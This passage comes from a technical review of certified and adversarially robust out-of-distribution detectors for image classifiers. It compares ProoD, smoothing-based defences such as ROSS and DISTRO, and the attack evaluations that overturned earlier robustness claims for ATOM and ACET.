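| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.5 | 19.7 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 65.7 | 90.7 | 86.9 |

ProoD's guarantees came with almost no loss of performance in ordinary use. It classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.91% for plain outlier exposure, and none of its reported clean AUCs was more than 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matched GOOD80's guarantee and was much more accurate. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with the same training outliers, it had a guaranteed AUC of 47.1 on CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 87.4%.

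The guarantees are weak for what a user needs. A guaranteed AUC of 46.1 doesn't rule out an attack that makes the detector worse than guessing, and an actual attack did so, lowering the AUC to 46.8. The guaranteed AUC and the AUC after attack never differ by more than about one point for the outliers in the table, so a tighter verification method would barely improve the guarantees. Meinke and colleagues also found no link between discriminator size and guaranteed AUC among ten architectures of five to eight layers.

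The discriminator's guarantee is better on its own than as part of ProoD, most clearly with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. The guarantee probably weakens so much in the mixture because the proof assumes that an attacker can raise the classifier's confidence to 100% on any outlier, while its confidence on familiar images is often much lower. If the classifier gives a genuine CIFAR-100 image a confidence of 60%, the mixture's confidence is also at most 60%. To guarantee that an outlier ranks below that image, the proof must show that $q$ stays below about 60% throughout the outlier's ball. The shift of 5 chosen for CIFAR-100 makes this very difficult.

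The discriminator can also be added to an existing classifier. Combining it with one trained with outlier exposure gave a guaranteed AUC of 44.7 on CIFAR-100 and 50.1 on flowers, and left clean detection practically unchanged. Training the classifier together with the mixture raised the guaranteed AUCs to 46.1 and 57.5.

### No guarantee at the usual threshold

ProoD guarantees almost nothing at the usual 95% threshold. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.01. "Guaranteed" is the proven upper bound on the share of attacked outliers that pass as in-distribution.

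| Detector | Outliers | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80, retrained | SVHN | 26.8 | 48.8 | 100.0 |
| GOOD80, retrained | LSUN classrooms | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| ProoD | SVHN | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProoD | LSUN classrooms | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | SVHN | 76.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

ProoD's guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 is 99.9% or 100%, and nearly every attacked outlier does pass as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold. GOOD80 withstood the same attacks much better, but its proof gives no useful bound, so a stronger attack could still defeat it.

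The threshold is demanding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it corresponds to 50% confidence in a ten-class ProoD model with a shift of 3. To reject an outlier whatever the attacker does to the classifier, $q$ must stay below 44% throughout the ball, which means the discriminator's probability before the shift must stay below 4%.

The discriminator used alone is a partial exception. On Restricted ImageNet, its guaranteed FPR95 was between 63.7% and 67.8% for flowers, aircraft and cars, so it provably rejects about a third of these outliers under any attack within the radius. However, it accepts more than half of them even when they are unaltered, whereas ProoD accepts 18.5% of the unaltered flowers and almost none of the aircraft and cars. An operator therefore has to choose between the discriminator's modest guarantee and ProoD's better detection of unaltered outliers.

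### What lies outside the certificate

A certificate covers only one outlier and the perturbation ball around it. The guaranteed AUC averages over the outliers in a test set, so it is a statistical estimate for new outliers of the same kind and may be wrong for other kinds. For example, GOOD's house-number network has a guaranteed AUC of 98.9 for classrooms but 73.5 for smooth noise. A deployed detector also can't check whether the original image had a certificate, because it receives only the altered one.

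The radius of 0.01 is about a third of the 8/255 common in research on robust classifiers. ProoD's proofs extend to the larger radius without retraining, but the guaranteed AUC falls from 46.1 to 39.2 for CIFAR-100 outliers and from 57.5 to 42.8 for flowers. The proofs also cover only perturbations bounded in the l-infinity norm, not rotations, colour shifts or large changes to a few pixels. Meinke and colleagues note that other threat models would require a method other than interval bounds.

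ProoD doesn't protect perturbed familiar images, but its discriminator can be combined with a classifier that does. Meinke and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Under attack at radius 0.01, the AUC against CIFAR-100 was 75.3 without the discriminator and 75.6 with it, far above standard ProoD's 46.8. But the combination's guaranteed AUC was only 14.3, and its clean accuracy was 87.4%. Standard ProoD has the better guarantee, while the combination looks much more robust in tests but could be defeated by a stronger attack.

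### Verifying a network after training

In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) try to certify networks that were not trained for certification. Their method accounts for some of the connections between units that interval bounds ignore.

The example with two identical hidden units shows the idea. Both units receive the same weighted sum, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Suppose the two sums, $v_1$ and $v_2$, could differ, but any difference carried a penalty:

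$$\text{ReLU}(v_1) - \text{ReLU}(v_2) - \lambda\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

In the real network $v_1 = v_2$, so the penalty is zero. The maximum of this expression over all $v_1$ and $v_2$ therefore can't be lower than the true maximum, whatever λ is. This maximum is 0.4, the interval bound, when λ = 0, and falls to 0.13 when λ = 2/3, much closer to the true maximum of 0.

Such a penalty weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. A full network has a penalty for every link between layers, which splits one very hard maximisation into an easier one for each layer. Gradient descent then searches for the multipliers that give the lowest bound. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

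Berrada and colleagues generalise the multipliers from numbers to functions, and the links from values to probability distributions. This lets them verify random networks, such as Bayesian neural networks or networks that keep dropout (randomly switching off units) active at test time. They prove that the best functions would give the exact maximum of such a network's expected output, but finding those functions is intractable in general. Their OOD experiments under attack use linear functions. The table compares the guaranteed AUC from a bound-propagation method with and without the multipliers.

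| Familiar set and outliers | Network | Radius | Bound propagation | With multipliers | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters | Small Bayesian network | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Digits, letters | Small Bayesian network | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Digits, letters | Convolutional, dropout | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| Digits, letters | Convolutional, dropout | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
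| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Largest dropout network | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

Going from no guarantee to 29.5 is real progress in verification, but the CIFAR-10 result has little value for security. A radius of 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, so if images are stored with the usual 256 levels, the ball around an image contains no other image that could be stored. The gaps between the last two columns are also far wider than ProoD's, so the actual robustness of these networks remains largely unknown.

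The computation takes about seven minutes per outlier for the largest network. The number of cases in one step also grows as $3^K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Ten classes give about 59,000 cases, which a cluster handles in milliseconds, but a hundred classes give roughly $5\times10^{47}$. Meinke and colleagues judge that training with interval bounds gives significantly better guarantees.

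The same framework can also bound the effect of random noise. Berrada and colleagues took a digit classifier trained with ACET and considered zero-mean noise, independent across pixels and at most 0.04 in each, without specifying its exact distribution. Interval bounds, which assume the worst possible noise, gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4. Taking the noise's statistical properties into account raised the guarantee to 23.2. This noise model may suit a faulty sensor, but the higher figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose pixel changes independently.

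### Certificates published in 2026

Most recent certificates for detectors prove something other than robust out-of-distribution detection. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) deals with altered familiar images. Its fully certified version uses a network whose output can't change by more than the input does in l2 distance. An image that a small perturbation has moved into the wrong class must then lie close to the boundary between classes, so the detector rejects everything in a band around the boundary. It provably catches every successful attack within the chosen radius, but a larger radius requires a wider band, which causes more false alarms. The detector would also accept an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, if it fell well inside the "truck" region.

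*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) applies a similar limit to the decoder of a reconstruction-based detector for numerical data. The limit provably keeps the reconstructions of points outside all the learned intervals close to one fixed output. As with GOOD, certification lowered accuracy on ordinary data. The certified version averaged an AUC of 85.1, compared with 90.8 for the unconstrained version, which remains the default.

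A detector can also satisfy its certificate and still miss nearly every attacked outlier. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that collects suspected outliers during use and learns from them. Its certificate limits how many familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags and how many end up in the collection. In a test, an attacker moved the features of each outlier up to 90% of the way towards the nearest familiar example. As certified, false alarms didn't rise, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The paper also proves that no detector without labels can avoid this failure once outliers resemble rare familiar inputs closely enough.

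Randomised smoothing methods average a model's output over many noisy copies of the input and can provide certificates without bounding each layer. The defence by Stoica and colleagues belongs to this family.

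## Can smoothing at test time protect an existing detector?

Unlike adversarial training and certified training, which produce a new network, smoothing at test time leaves the existing one unchanged. An operator can therefore use it without retraining the network, even with access only through a remote interface. The detector makes several noisy or otherwise altered copies of each input, scores them all and combines the scores. An attacker tunes a perturbation to one particular image, and the hope is that the perturbation raises the scores of the altered copies much less than the score of that image.

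### The guarantee behind median smoothing

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the scores, but energy and similar scores have no upper limit, so one extreme value can distort the average. If five noisy copies score 11, 12, 12, 13 and 20, the mean is 13.6 and the median is 12. Changing the last score to 2,000 raises the mean to 409.6 but leaves the median at 12. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing for this reason and used it to protect object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects in an image.

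Suppose the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let $Q_p(x)$ be the p-th percentile of the scores of the noisy copies of $x$, so that $Q_{50}(x)$ is the median. For every perturbation δ with an l2 length below ε,

$$Q_{100\,\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;Q_{50}(x+\delta)\;\le\;Q_{100\,\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. When ε equals σ, the attacked median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original scores. When ε is twice σ, the range widens to the 2nd and 98th.

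The upper limit follows from how far a perturbation can move the cloud of noisy copies. By definition, 84% of the copies of $x$ score no higher than $Q_{84}(x)$. Moving $x$ by a distance σ moves the whole cloud by the same distance. The low-scoring share shrinks most if a flat boundary separates low scores from high ones and lies one standard deviation from the cloud's centre, in the direction of the move. The move then brings the centre to the boundary, which still leaves half of the copies on the low side, so the new median can't exceed $Q_{84}(x)$. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to any score.

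For a detector with a threshold, taking the median score over noisy copies of an input is equivalent to a majority vote among the copies. If the detector rejects a share p > 1/2 of an outlier's noisy copies, the smoothed detector still rejects the outlier after any perturbation with l2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the copies rejected, this bound is 0.23, far below the 1.74 needed to cover all l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 in a CIFAR-sized image.

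More noise extends the radius, but a network trained on clean images performs poorly on noisy ones. Chiang and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25, 2,000 noisy copies per image and a denoising network in front of the object detector. Smoothing lowered average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, from 48.7% to about 32% on clean images, and the guaranteed average precision for perturbations up to 0.36 was only about 4%. Without the denoiser, they were 9.5% and 0.4%. An actual attack lowered the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so the detector may be much more robust than the proof guarantees. But the attack may have been weak, because it estimated its gradients from only five noisy copies.

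In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) studied smoothing for Dirichlet-based models, which output a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The class probabilities are $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these numbers and works like a count of the evidence. Outputs of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give two classes 50% each, but the second indicates far more evidence for that split. An outlier should therefore get a low $\alpha_0$.

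This extra signal did not make the models robust. Perturbations aimed at the uncertainty estimate could make outliers look certain and familiar inputs look uncertain. In the 2021 version of the study, Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing significantly increased robustness, while adversarial training had only a minor effect. They also used smoothing to certify the decision between familiar inputs and outliers. Such a certificate doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

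### ROSS: the median and the spread

The defence by Stoica and colleagues, called ROSS, also uses the spread of the noisy scores. Their idea is that a network behaves smoothly around familiar images and erratically around outliers, so an outlier's score should vary more under noise. ROSS scores an input in four steps:

1. It makes 25 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 and computes an existing score, such as GEN, for each.
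2. It takes the median $m$ of these scores.
3. It computes the median absolute deviation $s$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$. For the five scores above, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 8, so $s$ is 1.
4. It adds a bonus for stability if $m$ exceeds a gate $g$:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}(x)=\min(g,m)+\max(0,\,m-g)\Big(1+\frac{w}{s}\Big)$$

The gate is the 5th percentile of the medians of held-out familiar images, and the weight $w$ is 0.05. If the gate is 10 and an input's median is 12, a deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 13, and a deviation of 1 gives 12.1. An input with a median of 8 is below the gate, so its score stays at 8. Without the gate, ROSS would also add a bonus to outliers whose scores are low but very stable. Dividing the median by the deviation instead gave an average AUC of 39.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.7 for ROSS.

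The bonus never moves an input's score from one side of the gate to the other. An operator who uses the gate as the threshold, and so accepts about 95% of familiar images, therefore gets the same decisions as with plain median smoothing. Yet Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS lowered the average FPR95 with GEN from 53.8% to 45.8% on unaltered outliers. That gain must come from a threshold other than the gate, perhaps because the held-out and test images had different 5th percentiles, or because the experiment computed FPR95 by another convention. The gain also depends on the underlying score, since the median alone did slightly better than ROSS with fDBD. With GEN on CIFAR-100, the two were practically equal.

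The choice of noise level matters more. The table gives the AUC of ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier sets.

| Noise σ | No attack | Outliers attacked, 4/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 | Familiar images attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 | 55.8 |

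On clean images, the detector scores more than six points lower at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.025, though Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at σ = 0.1 as minimal. At σ = 0.25, attacks lower the score little, mainly because it is already low on clean images.

Scoring an image took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6, a small increase because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. But a card that is already fully occupied would have to do up to 25 times the work.

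### Attacks that raise or lower the score

ODIN and PRO also perturb each input before scoring it, but ODIN always does so to raise the score and PRO to lower it. Stoica and colleagues argue that each therefore resists only one kind of attack, with ODIN coping better when an attacker raises the scores of outliers and PRO when an attacker lowers the scores of familiar images. Their AUCs at 4/255 can be used to check this by comparing each method with its underlying score.

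| Score | CIFAR-10, familiar images attacked | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, familiar images attacked | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.7 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| ODIN | 50.4 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| fDBD | 58.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 58.5 |

The CIFAR-100 results match the paper's description, except that its text swaps ODIN's two figures. Each method helps against one attack and does slightly worse than its baseline against the other. On CIFAR-10, ODIN makes almost no difference against either attack, while PRO helps against both, though much more when the attacker lowers the scores of familiar images. In these results, then, the methods tend to help against only one of the two attacks, but not always.

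ROSS performs almost equally well against both kinds of attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raises fDBD's AUC from 17.9 to 58.8 when outliers are attacked, and from 35.5 to 59.1 when familiar images are. These are large gains for a method that needs no retraining, but 58.8 is not far above the 50 expected from guessing, and the detector still accepts 82% of the attacked outliers at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS has an AUC below 50 at this radius.

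### What the attacks on ROSS were aimed at

An attacker can compute gradients of ROSS's score even though ROSS computes it without them. Each of the 25 scores changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the score on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and follow the average. The absence of gradients in ROSS's own computation therefore doesn't make it inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks, as Stoica and colleagues conclude it does.

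The attacks in the main experiments targeted only the underlying score of the image without noise, raising or lowering it before ROSS scored the result. Such an attack can end on a narrow peak, where the exact image scores highly but its noisy copies don't. An attack on ROSS itself would look for a broad region of high scores.

An appendix reports one attack that targeted ROSS directly, averaging gradients over the noise. It was run at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, against a version of ROSS with only five copies. It was weaker than the attack on the underlying score, leaving the AUC about three points higher. Stoica and colleagues take this as support for their main tests, and they cite earlier work that found no advantage in averaging unless σ is at least 0.5. But an attacker targeting ROSS could reuse the attack on the underlying score, so the best attack on ROSS must be at least as strong. The result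 shows that this search was poor, probably because its gradients were noisy.

The AUCs for ROSS are therefore upper bounds, and the true values may be well below them. The median's guarantee is too weak to show how robust ROSS is. Even if the detector refused all 25 noisy copies of an outlier, that would prove with 99.9% confidence only that it refuses at least 76% of all possible noisy copies. The certified l2 radius would then be 0.07, or about a third of a grey level per value. A more informative test would average each gradient over a hundred or more noisy copies and use several random starts. Forty steps with a hundred copies take 4,000 passes through the network, which is little computation for images of this size.

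### Mixing the input with other images

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) introduces MixDiff, which makes altered copies by blending the input with other images instead of adding random noise. It then compares the effect with that of blending on familiar images. MixDiff needs only the model's outputs, so it also works through a remote interface.

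Suppose a classifier without a class for trains calls a picture of a train "bus". MixDiff blends the picture with several auxiliary images, such as a camel, and does the same to genuine pictures of buses. If the model relied on a superficial likeness to a bus, its prediction for the train should become uncertain faster. With $U$ as the entropy of the class probabilities, which is higher for uncertain predictions, the comparison is

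$$D(x)=\frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[U\big(a_r x+(1-a_r)x_i\big)-U^{*}_{ir}\Big]$$

Here the $x_i$ are $N$ auxiliary images, the $a_r$ are $R$ mixing ratios, and $U^{*}_{ir}$ is the entropy obtained from familiar images of the predicted class under the same mixing. The detector adds a multiple of $D(x)$ to the input's own entropy and rejects the input if the total is too high. One setting used 14 auxiliary images and seven ratios, which makes 98 blends per input, but two blends were enough to improve detection of unaltered outliers.

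Lee, Byun and colleagues tested MixDiff on CLIP, treating six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other four as outliers. The table shows the AUC under PGD attacks at 1/255.

| Score | Clean | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 89.9 | 47.4 | 13.8 | 2.7 |
| Entropy plus comparison | 90.6 | 54.7 | 31.8 | 8.8 |
| Comparison alone | 88.2 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 20.5 |

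MixDiff improves on entropy in every column, but when the outliers are attacked, all three scores do worse than guessing, even at this small radius. The attack also targeted only the entropy of the unmixed image. The comparison probably does better on its own because adding the entropy brings back the quantity that the attacker manipulated. An attacker could include the blends in the objective, using images of their own choice if the detector's auxiliary images are secret.

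### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Much of the detection performance lost to smoothing is lost because the network scoring the noisy images was not trained on noisy images. A diffusion model can remove most of the noise before scoring, as in diffusion purification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests a version of this on several image tasks, with the amount of Gaussian noise matched to one stage of the diffusion model's noise schedule.

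*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents DISTRO, a detector built in this way. DISTRO puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's certified discriminator, which still receives the original input. The diffusion model takes only one denoising step, because repeated steps could add details that weren't in the original image.

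The table gives AUCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over several outlier sets. Attacks and guarantees use an l-infinity radius of 0.01. The lower half compares networks with the same architecture and training outliers.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, published network | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| DISTRO, published network | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| ProoD, retrained | 96.9 | 64.6 | 63.4 |
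| DISTRO, retrained | 96.8 | 71.7 | 59.9 |

The denoiser barely lowers performance on clean images, but its benefit under attack drops from 19 points to seven in the second comparison, and from 19 points to less than three on CIFAR-100. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the random noise makes standard attacks much less effective, so the figures measured under attack may be too high. The guarantee comes from the discriminator's interval bounds, and the denoiser does not improve it.

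Franco and colleagues add a second certificate, based on smoothing, that applies to any classifier. Averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the confidence can change, to at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of l2 distance. If $p$ is the smoothed confidence at $x$ and exceeds one half, then for every δ shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

$$\text{smoothed confidence at } x+\delta \;\le\; p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

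A smoothed confidence of 60% gives a limit of 80%. Above about 66%, the limit exceeds 100% and says nothing.

The resulting "guaranteed" AUC for l2 perturbations, 89.0 for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, is not a lower bound on the worst case. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with a smoothed confidence of one half or less, but the experiment gives them a score of zero. An outlier with a smoothed confidence of 45% therefore counts as safely detected, although the proof doesn't rule out an attack that raises its confidence. The experiment also replaces the scores of familiar images with their upper limits, which can exaggerate how well the detector separates them from outliers. The radius varies between inputs and can be arbitrarily small.

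ATOM's results are another reason for caution. In the retrained comparison, its guaranteed AUC at an l-infinity radius of 0.01 is 97.6, but an attack of the same size lowered its AUC to 62.8. A valid guarantee can't exceed the AUC under an actual attack, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The smoothing certificate also takes a lot of computation. Each input requires 10,000 noisy copies, and in DISTRO each copy passes through both the diffusion model and the classifier. With σ = 0.12, even if all the copies agreed, the certified l2 radius would be only 0.38, while covering the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 requires 0.55. Ordinary scoring takes one pass, but the certificate applies to the average over the noise, not to the output of a single pass.

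## Which robustness claims survive attacks designed against them?

Every high AUC under attack is based on attacks that failed, and the detector's designers usually ran those attacks themselves. Robust detectors are also unusually hard to attack well, so a designer can easily overestimate their robustness.

### Flat regions and zero gradients

Robust training pushes a detector towards low, constant confidence around outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a classifier can easily be constant there, though an accurate one is unlikely to be constant around familiar images, where it has to tell classes apart. If every unit in one ReLU layer receives a negative sum around an outlier, the layer outputs only zeros, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is exactly zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, so it stays at its starting point and returns the confidence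 there as the highest it could find.

A variation on the earlier linear example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the truck logit is twice the output of a single ReLU unit, and the other nine logits are zero. The unit computes a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of size 0.1, and for some outlier that sum is −0.5. The unit outputs zero, so all ten logits are equal and the confidence is at its minimum of 10%. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the sum by 3.07, to 2.57, and the confidence to 95%. PGD can't find this change, because the gradient is zero until the sum becomes positive. Random starting points are unlikely to help, because random changes of 0.01 typically move the sum by about 0.06, and it must rise by more than 0.5 to become positive.

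This is gradient masking, and it can also block tests far from the data. Meinke and colleagues couldn't repeat their search for distant inputs that receive high confidence on GOOD, because its gradients there were exactly zero. GOOD's confidence was low in every direction they sampled, but nobody has shown that it is low in all directions.

### How to search a flat region

GOOD (Bitterwolf and colleagues) and ProoD (Meinke and colleagues) come from overlapping teams and describe several remedies. The first concerns where the attack starts, and no single starting point seems to work for every dataset. With handwritten digits and a radius of 0.3, random starts drawn from the full radius often landed in a flat region, so GOOD starts within 0.01 of the original image. It also tries an image with the contrast raised as far as the radius allows, in which pixel values above 0.7 become 1 and all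 others fall by 0.3, stopping at zero. For colour photographs, ProoD instead lowers the contrast by moving every value towards mid-grey. It also starts from three random points within the radius and from three copies of the image with barely measurable noise.

The step size also matters, because one long step can carry an image from a slope into a flat region. Both teams therefore used a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. It makes the next step 10% longer if the confidence rises, and otherwise goes back and halves the step.

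Another remedy, used by Bitterwolf and colleagues, is to start the search from the best attacked images found for all other networks. This mattered most for CEDA, which differs from outlier exposure only in the exact penalty on confident predictions for outliers. Without these starting images, CEDA looked much more robust than it was. In the ReLU example, such an image could supply the coordinated change that random noise can't.

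The ProoD paper also uses Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image and keeps each change that raises the score. Square Attack needs no gradient, but like gradient-based attacks, it has nothing to guide it while the score stays constant.

Finally, both teams kept the worst result for each image rather than for each attack. Suppose one attack raises the scores of half the outliers above those of every familiar image, and another does the same to the other half. Each attack alone leaves an AUC of 50, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0.

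Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that they may still have overestimated the robustness of some methods. ProoD allows a rare check on the attacks, because its proven bounds limit how much a better attack could achieve. In the main comparison of Meinke and colleagues, its guaranteed AUC is never more than 1.4 points below its AUC under attack, so the attack came very close to the worst case on those outliers. But the gap is 5.5 points on surface textures and almost 60 on uniform noise. An attack that works well on one detector and one kind of outlier can therefore fail on another.

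### ATOM and ACET

The most clearly reversed claims are those for ATOM and ACET, which train on perturbed outliers. ATOM's designers reported near-perfect AUCs for both methods under attacks of radius 8/255, and released the trained networks. Meinke and colleagues attacked these networks at a radius of 0.01, about a third as large, which should have been easier to withstand. They also retrained both methods using the original code but their own architecture, a radius of 0.01, and OpenImages photographs as training outliers. The table gives each network's accuracy and its AUC when the outliers are attacked at 0.01. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

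| Network | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | SVHN | LSUN classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOM, released | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ATOM, retrained | 93.6 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET, released | 91.5 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET, retrained | 93.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM, released | 75.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
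| CIFAR-100, ATOM, retrained | 68.3 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ACET, released | 74.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ACET, retrained | 73.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 12.8 |

Three of the four released networks fail against perturbations within a radius of 0.01. The robustness claims for these three at 8/255 can't be right either, because the larger perturbation ball contains the smaller one. The original attacks must have missed images that the later attacks found.

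A long attack can also miss a detector's weaknesses. The black-box search by Yoon and colleagues barely lowered an ATOM network's AUC on images of house numbers at the same radius. The attacks of Meinke and colleagues reduced the released ATOM network's AUC on such images from 99.6 to 8.6. The two may be the same network, since both had an AUC of 99.6 before the attacks.

Two of the eight networks withstood the attacks reasonably well: the released ACET network for CIFAR-10 and the retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100. Each was the least accurate of the four networks for its dataset. Eight networks are too few to establish a rule, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so a defence that barely lowers it deserves extra suspicion unless it has a proof, as ProoD does.

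ACET's results on CIFAR-10 also show that a robustness figure may apply to one trained network rather than to the method. Bitterwolf and colleagues had trained their own ACET network with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. Under attack at 0.01, it kept an AUC of 74.5 on CIFAR-100 and 88.0 on house numbers. ACET was therefore robust in two trainings but not in a third, which used different outliers and a different architecture. Either change could be responsible, but Meinke and colleagues also found that training ATOM and ACET gave inconsistent results, sometimes with almost no robustness.

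The original robustness claim for ACET on CIFAR-10 remains unresolved. The Tübingen tests at radius 8/255 covered only the retrained networks, which had been trained at radius 0.01. ACET's AUC in those tests was between 0.8% and 3.8%, but this doesn't show how the released network would perform at the radius it was trained for.

The average over several outlier sets can hide such failures. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-10 had an AUC under attack of 98.8 on iSUN's scene photographs but only 22.3 on new images from OpenImages, even though its training outliers came from OpenImages. The network was also much worse at detecting unaltered OpenImages pictures as outliers, with an AUC of 73.4 compared with 100.0 on iSUN. Testing only on iSUN and similar sets could have suggested almost perfect robustness.

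### End-to-end tests of earlier defences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who designed ATD, tested earlier detectors with end-to-end attacks, which follow the gradient from the detection score back to the pixels. One of these detectors was OSAD, a robust classifier with added denoising layers and a reconstruction loss, whose designers had attacked only the classifier. On CIFAR-10, OSAD's detection AUC was 81.3 under an attack on the classifier but 54.4 under an attack on the detection score. The attack on the detection score did less harm to classification accuracy, leaving it at 77.7%, compared with 41.9% under the attack on the classifier.

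The next table gives AUCs for four other detectors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. OpenGAN, which ATD builds on, trains a discriminator to tell familiar inputs from generated ones.

| Detector | Clean | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| ALOE, confidence score | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
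| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 PGD steps against ATOM but only ten against the other three detectors. Ten steps were enough to show that these detectors fail, and a longer attack could only have lowered the figures.

ATD's result needs a stronger test because it is a claim of robustness. Its AUC of 69.3 with both familiar images and outliers attacked comes from 100 PGD steps with one random start. Results for the same kind of attack on ATOM suggest this may be too weak. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and outliers attacked at 8/255, that attack left ATOM with an AUC of 72.8, whereas Meinke and colleagues reduced the AUC of the released CIFAR-100 network to 15.0 or less at a third of the radius. The outlier sets differed and the networks may have too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But if the networks were the same, the single-start attack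 missed most of the harmful images for at least some kinds of outlier.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also looked for gradient masking by giving ATD images that had fooled seven other detectors. With both sides attacked, ATD's AUC stayed between 86.5 and 92.8. These images lowered the AUC less than the direct attack did, as expected if ATD's gradients are useful. But each image came from a single gradient step on the other detector, and nobody used them as starting points for a further search on ATD, as the GOOD team did. The most damaging images came from a classifier trained with HAT, the same method that produces ATD's features, so a longer attack on that classifier would be a natural next test.

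The HALO comparison, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues at a different university, confirms that ATOM fails against an attacker who can alter familiar images. ATD's AUC is lower in the same comparison, at 48.9 without extra training images, which weakens the case that it reliably beats guessing under a two-sided attack.

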